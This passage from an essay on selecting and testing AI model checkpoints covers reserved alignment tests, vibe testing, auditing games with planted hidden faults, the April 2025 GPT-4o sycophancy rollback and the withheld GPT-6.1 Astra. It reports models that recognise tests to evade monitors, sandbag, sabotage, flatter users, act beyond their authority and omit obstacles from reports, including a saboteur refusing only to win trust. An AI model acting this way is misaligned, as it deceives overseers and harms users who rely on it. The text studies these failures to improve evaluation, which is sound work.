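Selection makes this problem worse. Suppose half of the misaligned candidates from method A recognise the test and always pass, while the test still catches 80 percent of the others. Of the 30 misaligned candidates, 18 now pass, and they make up 20 percent of all the candidates that pass. Fifteen of those 18 can recognise the test, so the share with this ability has risen from half of the original misaligned candidates to five sixths of those that pass. This happens without anyone training the models to deceive, because the misaligned candidates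 the team discarded were all ones that could not recognise the test.

Critics have made related points about recent system cards. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's flagship model, accepts that Astra behaves much better in practical use than its predecessor, but argues that a higher alignment score is weak evidence about a model so good at recognising tests and evading monitors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) adds that the AI judges in Anthropic's alignment assessment are very similar to one another. It argues that the card offers more reassurance than its evidence supports, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

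Similarity between judges matters because extra tests help only if they make different mistakes. Two independent tests that each catch 80 percent of misaligned candidates would together miss only 4 percent of them, which would reduce the misaligned share of method B's passing candidates from 64 percent with one test to 26 percent with both. If both tests miss the same candidates, the share stays at 64 percent.

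### A test used once

A team can protect itself by reserving at least one good alignment test for the end. Staff keep it out of training and don't use it to choose between checkpoints. They write down in advance what result would stop the release, then run the test once on the model they intend to ship. Ideally it is a different kind of test from the ones they used earlier, such as an audit by investigators who haven't worked on the model.

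In the example where staff changed the training until all 100 candidates passed, 18 were still misaligned. If a reserved test caught 80 percent of those 18 and flagged no sound models, the misaligned share of passing candidates would fall to 4 percent. A model that hides its faults well might also pass the reserved test, so the real improvement could be smaller.

The main drawback is that if staff study a failure and retrain the model to avoid it, the reserved test becomes another development test, and they need a new one for the next attempt. Good tests take a lot of work to make and run. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5 took many person-days of expert time and included manual review of hundreds of transcripts.

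A team can also make a test unreliable by accidentally training a model on material related to it. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an Anthropic study of deceptive behaviour, so Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that study.

Staff who reserve a test until the end can trust its result, but they give up the chance to find a fault months earlier, when it would have been easy to fix. When they finally run the test, retraining is most expensive and a launch date may already be set, so they need to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

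## Testing a model by talking to it

Benchmarks and alignment tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Talking to a candidate model can expose other serious faults within minutes, but an afternoon of good conversation is weak evidence that the model has none.

### What testers do

Developers publish little about how their own staff test models by talking to them, so the fullest published description covers users instead. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, and 82 percent had vibe-tested a model. Nearly three quarters of those who described their methods tried tasks from their own work, and about two thirds compared different models' responses. Half checked the tone or personality, and 45 percent gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model would handle them. Only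 39 percent ran the same prompt more than once, although responses vary by chance. About half improvised their prompts each time, and a tenth had a consistent set.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They listed what testers vary, such as the task, the persona and the strictness of the instructions, and what testers notice in the responses. Besides correctness, testers commented on whether a response was clear or sounded robotic, and whether they could use it without further work.

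In the survey, 86 percent of those who answered had encountered a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. One such model was enough to answer yes, so the figure is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it seems. When asked how closely impressions and scores usually match, half the respondents chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The respondents were users, nearly all of them technical, rather than laboratory staff choosing a checkpoint. Staff have a harder task because their candidates are often nearly identical and nobody else has tried them yet. Some staff prepare for it. The Olmo team, for example, wrote its own vibe-test questions.

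Testers also need to continue some conversations for many turns and pose as different kinds of user, because some faults depend on context. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden faults and measured how often an investigator found them. One model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, so a tester who asks only one question will miss the change. Another gives only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

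### How the wording of a prompt can change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues tested how much a tester's prompts matter. They took 100 short programming problems and had a model rewrite each one for four imaginary users. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit. The beginner's version is a long paragraph with requests for readable code, plain-language explanations and a few small experiments to try.

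Two models then answered each prompt. If only one answer passed the problem's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise, judge models compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted to suit the imaginary user. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company. The last column is a control, for which the researchers reworded the prompts without adding anything about the user.

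| Imaginary user | Original prompt | Rewritten for the user | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. The judges therefore preferred GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner who typed the bare question, but they usually preferred GPT-5.1 once the prompt asked for explanations. If real beginners ask for explanations, a tester who types bare questions and imagines how a beginner would react could easily reject the model those beginners would prefer.

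The size of the change is uncertain because the judges were models, and two of the three were the models being compared. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed well with the judges on the original prompts, but only eight of the comparisons used rewritten prompts, and those results were inconclusive. The 0.77 may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. The effect also varied between pairs of models. When the researchers compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, rewriting the prompts for a beginner left the larger model's win rate at 0.54.

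### SmolLM3 and the missing system messages

A vibe test at Hugging Face revealed a problem that benchmarks had missed. Evaluation scores for the first fine-tuned version of SmolLM3 looked fine, but when staff used the system message to give the model personas, such as a pirate, it ignored everything they put there.

The fault came from a bug in the code that prepared the training data. The bug emptied the field for custom instructions in every example, and the software filled it with a default system message introducing the model as a helpful assistant named SmolLM. In one training conversation, a user asks for help with an iPhone and the assistant answers as a vampire. The system message should have told the model to be a vampire technologist, but the example contained only the default message. The model therefore could not learn that the system message determines the character, and it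 tended to switch character at random in the middle of a conversation.

The two SystemChats datasets, whose personas depended on this field, supplied about two thirds of the mixture's tokens. The bug had therefore damaged much of the training data, but fixing it did not change the evaluation scores.

Hugging Face advises teams to always vibe-test their models and predicts that they will find subtle bugs in their data "more often than not". The advice is sound, but the prediction comes from one team's experience, and developers are more likely to write about a vibe test that found a bug than about one that missed it. This bug was also unusually easy to find by talking to the model. The model ignored every system message, so a single test with a pirate persona was enough to reveal the problem. If the code had emptied only one message in fifty, staff would probably not have noticed.

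An automatic test could also have caught the bug, for example by giving the model 50 personas and checking whether it adopted them. Conversation helped because nobody had thought to write that test, just as nobody had tested whether an earlier model would answer a greeting with equations. Now that the team knows about the bug, a test can detect it more reliably than more conversation can.

### How many conversations it takes

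Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, and a tester has n conversations with the model. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 percent of conversations, a researcher has a 39 percent chance of seeing it in 50 conversations and a 95 percent chance in 300.

| Fault rate | 50 conversations | 300 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
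|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

By the same formula, a fault that occurs in nearly 6 percent of conversations would fail to appear in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. A tester who sees no fault in 50 conversations therefore can't rule out a rate that high. If the model has a million conversations a day, that rate would mean almost 60,000 faulty ones.

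Comparing two candidates is harder still. Suppose one candidate shows a fault in 2 percent of conversations and the other in 6 percent, and a tester has 50 conversations with each. The worse candidate will show more faults 78 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the two will tie or the better one will look worse.

These figures hold only if the tester's conversations are a random sample of real use. A tester who knows roughly where to look can find a fault in far fewer conversations. Suppose the 1 percent fault arises only when users ask for feedback on their own writing, which they do in 2 percent of conversations. Half of those conversations then have the fault, so a tester who tries five has a 97 percent chance of seeing it. Staff who know what they changed in the latest round of training can often guess well where to look. The pirate prompt was also a targeted probe, since the team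 had added persona data to the mixture and wanted to know whether it had worked.

Similar prompts are less likely to reveal a fault than the formula suggests. Suppose the 50 conversations consist of ten variations on each of five topics, and each topic either always triggers the fault or never does. The tester has then sampled only five independent cases, and the chance of finding a 1 percent fault falls to about 5 percent. Someone who tests every model with the same few riddles may therefore learn very little in an hour, even if the testing feels thorough.

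The tester must also recognise the fault. If testers notice a fault only half the times it appears, their chance of detecting one that occurs in 1 percent of conversations drops from 39 to 22 percent over 50 random conversations. Testers can easily see when a model ignores an instruction to talk like a pirate, but they may not be able to tell a confident wrong answer about a drug interaction from a right one.

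### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure how well investigators do by running an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The teams used specialised auditing tools as well as conversation, so their success doesn't show that talking to the model would have been enough.

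Investigators did much worse in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people examined five models to determine which ones were hiding their abilities. The people who prepared the models had also given some of them harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They had flagged all three models that weren't hiding their abilities, largely because the oddities looked suspicious. With more access to the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than they would average by tossing a coin.

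The models in that game came from opponents who were trying to fool the investigators, so they were probably harder to judge than an ordinary faulty checkpoint. But false alarms matter in ordinary testing too. Every model has quirks, so a tester who looks for problems will find something odd. A team that discards a good candidate because of a harmless quirk may replace it with a worse one.

*AuditBench* covers many more models. It uses an AI agent as the investigator because people can't play the same game twice. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

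Chat worked well for finding behaviours that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery or attempts to form an emotional bond. It often failed when the behaviour depended on the subject. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation, and the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. The agent also rarely discovered that another model favoured Anthropic researchers. This is to be expected, since few conversations happen to involve the particular subject or user that triggers such a behaviour.

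The best method raised success to 58 percent. An auxiliary model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text rather than in the chat format, where it had learned to hide its behaviour. The gain almost disappeared for the models that were hardest to audit. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and skilled people might have done better with chat alone.

### When testers make the same mistake

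Extra testers, like extra alignment tests, add little if they all miss the same faults. If five testers each have an independent 30 percent chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one spots it is 83 percent. If they all catch and miss the same faults, that chance is still only 30 percent.

Colleagues who build language models probably have similar tastes. In the programming experiment, GPT-5.1 won 3 percent of comparisons on the original prompts when the judges took the beginner's point of view and 91 percent when they took the advanced developer's. A team of experienced programmers might all choose GPT-5.1 and take their agreement as strong evidence that it is the better model, when it only shows that they want the same things from a model.

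When only one answer was correct, it won regardless of which user the judges had in mind. Given the same numbers, GPT-5.1 can have been the only correct model in at most 3 percent of cases, and GPT-OSS-20B in at most 8 percent. In the remaining cases, roughly nine in ten, both answers passed the tests or both failed, and the verdict depended on stylistic qualities such as clarity and tone.

Style is a reasonable way to choose between two correct answers, but a tester often can't tell whether both are correct. In the survey, 92 percent of respondents said that correctness matters most or among the most, and only a third chose tone. Yet a reader notices tone within seconds, while checking a legal or medical answer may take an hour. A tester who gets through 50 conversations in an afternoon will mostly judge style, whatever they intend.

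Models that recognise a test can mislead informal testers too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed one of these models to deploy another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was real or a test, and noted that refusing might win it trust and more autonomy for sabotage later. It then refused, which would have reassured a tester who read only the refusal.

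Riddles, trick questions and pirate prompts look like tests because few people outside AI development use them. Testers can make their prompts look less like tests by modelling them on real requests, including the missing details and messy attachments. They should also read the model's reasoning where it is available, though it may not mention everything that affects the response.

### A more careful vibe test

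A few changes make informal testing more informative while keeping its main strength, the freedom to follow up on something odd. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new candidate is better than the model it currently offers.

Before anyone talks to the candidate model, the testers write 200 questions. Many are based on real use and cover several languages and levels of expertise. Others test what the latest training changed, and some open long conversations in which the tester poses as a particular user. Writing the questions first stops testers from choosing prompts that suit a model they already like.

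Software then shows the two models' responses side by side, without names and in random order. A developer who knows which model is new, or who spent months building it, will find it hard to judge fairly. The order also affects judgments, so Itzhak and colleagues showed their judge models every pair in both orders.

Several testers share the questions, including some from outside the team and people who know the subjects well enough to catch errors. Each tester records a verdict before discussing it with anyone. On the form, testers mark whether each response is correct separately from which one they prefer, so that an appealing but wrong answer doesn't count as a win. The team logs the prompts, responses, model versions, settings and testers' reasons. It can then report a specific result, such as three serious faults in 240 conversations, instead of a general impression that the model was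 fine.

The team also decides in advance what result would change its mind. It might require testers to prefer the candidate on at least 113 of the 200 questions. If the two models were equally good, the candidate would pass by luck about 4 percent of the time. If testers truly preferred it 60 percent of the time, it would pass about 86 percent of the time. With 60 questions and a threshold of 37, the same candidate would pass only about 45 percent of the time, so a small test would often reject a real improvement.

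Serious faults need a separate rule, because otherwise a popular model could win the vote despite having one. For example, if a tester finds a serious fault and can reproduce it in 3 of 20 further attempts, the team halts the release until someone explains it. The rule should also cover vaguer doubts, such as those of the OpenAI testers who found a model slightly off in April 2025. A team might agree to investigate before release if two testers independently report the same unease.

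Each tester should also have an hour or two to improvise, since a written list covers only what someone thought to include. The team can turn any faults the testers find into written questions for the next round. It should also replace some of the old questions, since it will have adjusted its models to them.

### Using another model to ask the questions

A model can hold thousands of conversations with every candidate, which people can't do. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain language, for example telling an auditor model to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the target model disables a monitoring system. The auditor turns the instruction into a scenario: it writes the system message, plays the user, and simulates the files and tools that the target uses. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back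 to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, including deception and self-preservation, and researchers read the highest-scoring conversations.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models each served as the auditor, which produced 555 conversations with each target. One person would need more than 90 hours to hold 555 conversations of ten minutes each.

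Petri still depends on people to decide what to look for. Anthropic found that current models weren't particularly good at inventing detailed strategies, and that Petri worked best with specific instructions. The sample instructions lean towards dramatic situations such as sabotage and whistleblowing, so they would be unlikely to reveal a fault such as answering greetings with equations. Anthropic also warns that the judge model's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and it found slight evidence that some judge models give higher scores to models from their own family.

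Tests with planted faults give mixed results. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But when Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent summaries of Petri's conversations, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. The effect varied by behaviour. Successful runs rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that give in to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals. Agents that read the summaries asked far fewer questions and often pursued suspicions based on them. Human testers might make the same mistake if they read an automated report before talking to the model.

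Treutlein and colleagues tested combining automated and human work. They ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on five models, three of them saboteurs, with about 700 instructions and 2,100 conversations. The automated summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The other two had sabotaged tasks and stated their intentions in individual conversations, but this didn't stand out in the averages because all five models also misbehaved in more ordinary ways. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read a selection of the highest-scoring conversations without knowing which models were which, and classified all five correctly within two hours.

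This is encouraging evidence for having people read transcripts, though it comes from one auditor and five models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. Staff testing a new candidate usually don't know whether it has a fault or what kind to expect.

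## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when metrics overruled testers

Testers who notice something odd in a candidate model still have to persuade whoever decides on its release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company released the update anyway because its measurements looked good. Within days it withdrew the update because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

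### How the update became sycophantic

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

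Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the candid response still leads by 0.6 points, and with any two, by 0.2. With all three, the flattering response leads by 0.2, so training makes flattery more likely. A team that tested the changes one at a time would find the model candid in every test.

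The real changes weren't all rewards, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of their effects. But the example shows why a team has to test the combined model for each fault it cares about. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, though none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check, including A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the new and current models.

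| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Set questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No problem reported |
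| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI calls vibe checks "a kind of human sanity check" for problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. Testers ask whether the model seems helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Because vibe checks are meant to catch what the other tests miss, they are most useful when they disagree with those tests, so the disagreement was a poor reason to discount them.

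The testers' doubts had little formal weight, however. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also had no rule for blocking a launch because a model felt wrong to testers.

The testers' doubts were also vague. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. It says some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them.

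The A/B tests were not very independent evidence for the update, because OpenAI had just trained the model on users' ratings and the A/B measures also included users' ratings. If people reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. Testing more users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have shown whether they liked it for a bad reason.

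OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to withhold an update with good results. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery, and some of the responses they posted were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

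By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within three days, users had exposed a fault that the company's review process had let through.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It describes competing versions of the update, which OpenAI's account leaves out, and a more specific objection from the testers than OpenAI reported.

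According to the report, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested them with users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

If that is right, the company's selection method may have added to the problem. The remaining versions may have differed by chance in how much they flattered people, and choosing the one users liked best would then tend to pick a more flattering one, even if the training rewards had been perfectly balanced.

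Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The report describes the model as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", but both accounts could be accurate. A complaint about over-the-top language is about tone, and staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test finding. The employees were also recalling events months later, when the fault was well known. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague. Georgetown Law asked what the company's internal messages showed about what it knew before the launch, and those messages would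 be better evidence than either account.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had already called too sycophantic. They say OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, the company again accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better measured performance, but this time it did so knowingly.

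### Whether a vague warning justifies a delay

Testers raise false alarms, so a developer can't sensibly stop every launch that makes one of them uneasy. Whether it should delay depends on how often the testers are right and how bad it would be to delay a good update or launch a bad one.

Suppose that 5 percent of updates are seriously faulty. Testers flag 60 percent of the faulty updates and 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the results would be:

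| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged update is faulty is 30/125, or 24 percent. Most flags are false alarms, but a flagged update is still nearly five times as likely to be faulty as it was before testing.

Let H be the harm from releasing a faulty update and D the cost of a delay, and assume that staff would use the delay to find and fix any fault. Delaying a flagged update is right when

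0.24 × H > D

or when H is more than about 4.2 times D. For an update that nobody flagged, the probability of a fault is 20/875, or 2.3 percent, so H would have to be about 44 times D. The testers' opinion should therefore decide the matter whenever the harm is between roughly 4 and 44 times the cost of delay.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If staff would find the fault only half the time, H would have to exceed 8.3 times D. If testers flagged 30 percent of sound updates instead of 10 percent, a flagged update would be faulty only 9.5 percent of the time, and H would have to exceed 10.5 times D.

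Good A/B results can raise the probability that a flagged update has a serious fault. Suppose the serious faults are mostly forms of flattery, so that 90 percent of faulty updates do well with test users, compared with 60 percent of sound ones. Of the 125 flagged updates, 27 faulty ones and 57 sound ones would then do well. The probability of a fault among these would be 32 percent, up from 24 percent for all flagged updates. If the suspected fault were one that annoys users, such as slow or confused answers, a good A/B result would be reassuring. A team therefore needs some idea of what the testers are worried about before weighing that against users' approval.

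The best response to a vague flag is often a short investigation. Staff could write a few hundred messages describing bad plans and false beliefs, then count how often the old and new models endorse them. Suppose this test catches 80 percent of the faulty updates and wrongly fails 5 percent of the sound ones. Among the 125 flagged updates, about 96 would pass, and 6 of those would be faulty. After a few days' work, the team could release any update that passed with a 6 percent risk that it was faulty. OpenAI would not have had to invent this kind of test in April 2025, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

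No developer has published what share of its updates turn out to be seriously faulty, how often testers flag faulty or sound ones, or what value it puts on a week's delay, so outsiders can't replace these assumptions with real figures. OpenAI's record is too short for a useful estimate of the share that are faulty. If one of its five major GPT-4o updates was seriously faulty, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. Even a developer would find it difficult to measure how often testers flag sound updates, because if it withholds a flagged update, it may never learn how that update would have behaved in use.

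Even without these figures, the case for delay in April 2025 looks strong. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so users would have lost little by waiting a week. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for advice about their health or relationships. It's hard to believe a short delay would have done even a quarter as much harm as releasing a seriously faulty model to all of them.

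### What OpenAI promised

In the same account, OpenAI promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it;
- block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
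- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise matters most. Willison thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The company itself mainly concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Those tests were clearly worth having, but they protect users only against a repeat of the same fault. The next fault may be one that nobody has measured, and the outcome will then depend again on how the company responds to a tester's unease.

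Outsiders could confirm little at first. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. OpenAI also hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide on a release, and the public didn't know who had authorised the April update.

The promise about sycophancy evaluations has the clearest result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a result on a separate test would be. The card gave better evidence from early use, where sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less among paying users.

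Later system cards may give sycophancy less prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for it in the sections on health, hallucination and alignment, though they include one for deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy, but without a heading, readers can't easily track sycophancy results from one model to the next.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision also persisted. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The target doesn't break any of the promises, but it gives staff a reason to favour metrics over testers' judgment, as happened in April.

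### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did stop a release because of a model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October to succeed the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had built it to do harder tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

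In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating about its work.

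Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. The company had therefore rejected only a post-training candidate, much as it might have rejected HH.

Both candidates were better in ways users would appreciate and worse in ways they might not notice at first. OpenAI released the first and withheld the second. The later decision fits its promise to treat deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, but it doesn't show that the company would now act on impressions alone, because this time it had test results. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents.

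On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier version. Users waited two and a half to seven weeks past the planned October launch for a newer Astra.

The new model was still weak in one of the areas that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Disclosing this is consistent with the promise to explain known limitations. But without GPT-6.1's scores or the threshold it missed, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard.

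### Formal tests and impressions

A formal test specifies the situation and what counts as a failure, so staff can run it on two models and compare the counts. It can also cover far more cases than a tester could read. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A count is also easier to defend in a launch meeting. If a model endorses 31 of 100 bad plans and its predecessor endorsed 12, people can argue about whether 31 is acceptable, but they can't dismiss the result as a matter of taste.

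A tester's remark that a model feels off doesn't show how often the model fails, and a colleague may disagree with it. But in April 2025, someone would have had to suspect that flattery was the problem before OpenAI could count how often the model endorsed bad plans.

OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so its good scores may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary work. An experienced colleague who has used the model on real tasks for a month might notice if it behaves worse there than in tests, but this will help only if the company has decided beforehand how to respond to that person's objections.

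## Recording and disclosing training decisions

OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of what testers had said before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A dated note in the testers' own words could have settled the disagreement. Training software automatically saves a run's settings and scores, but it can't record why a team kept one checkpoint and discarded another. The people who made the choice have to write that down themselves, before they know how the model turned out.

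### What a useful record contains

A record should list every candidate the team considered and give each finalist's scores, along with how much those scores are likely to vary by chance. It should also include the team's rule for choosing among candidates and the date the team set that rule.

The record should also name whoever made the decision and quote any objections verbatim. "Over-the-top language" would have been a more useful warning than "slightly off". If the team departed from its rule, someone should explain why.

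Suppose a company is updating an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Which model to release as the March update |
| Candidates | 26: eight checkpoints from each of three runs, plus two merges. All answered the same 500 development questions. |
| Finalists | A: last checkpoint of run 2 (the default). B: merge of the last checkpoints of runs 1 and 3 (highest development score). |
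| Rule, set 2 March | Release A unless B leads by at least 2 points on 2,000 new questions. Investigate if two testers independently report the same problem. |
| Scores, 9 March | A 67.9%, B 70.1%. Only B was right on 122 questions and only A on 78. Lead: 2.2 points, plus or minus 1.4. |
| Objections | Two testers, separately: B "caves when I insist on something false". |
| Investigation | 200 messages in which a user insists on a false claim. A gave in 14 times, B 31 times. |
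| Decision, 12 March | Release A. Decided by R. Osei, head of post-training. |
| Departure from the rule | The rule favours B but sets no limit on giving in to false claims. Osei judged that 2.2 points of accuracy didn't justify doubling that fault. |
| Dissent | L. Marek, head of evaluation, would release B. The testers who objected also wrote the 200 messages. |
| Next step | Someone else writes new messages. The team adds a limit on this fault to its rule before the next update. |

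Osei's decision is reasonable, but Marek has a point. Testers who already dislike a model may write messages that expose its particular weakness. Someone reading the entry a year later can weigh both arguments. If the team had written only "A released after evaluation", the next team might have reused B's recipe without knowing about the fault.

Reading the entries together can also reveal a habit that no single entry would show. Suppose a team departs from its rule eight times in two years, always in favour of the candidate that test users liked more. If departures were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The team may have had a good reason each time, but it should consider whether in practice it releases whichever candidate users like more.

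### Run manifests and promotion gates

Some practitioners already keep part of such a record. Verma recommends attaching a run manifest, a small file, to every checkpoint and every reported number. It lists the starting model, the dataset, the software versions, the random seeds, the scoring script and the file of raw results. Some fields hold hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone edits it. One hash covers the chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. If a team trains with one template and tests with another, its scores may be wrong without any error message, but comparing the two hashes reveals the mismatch.

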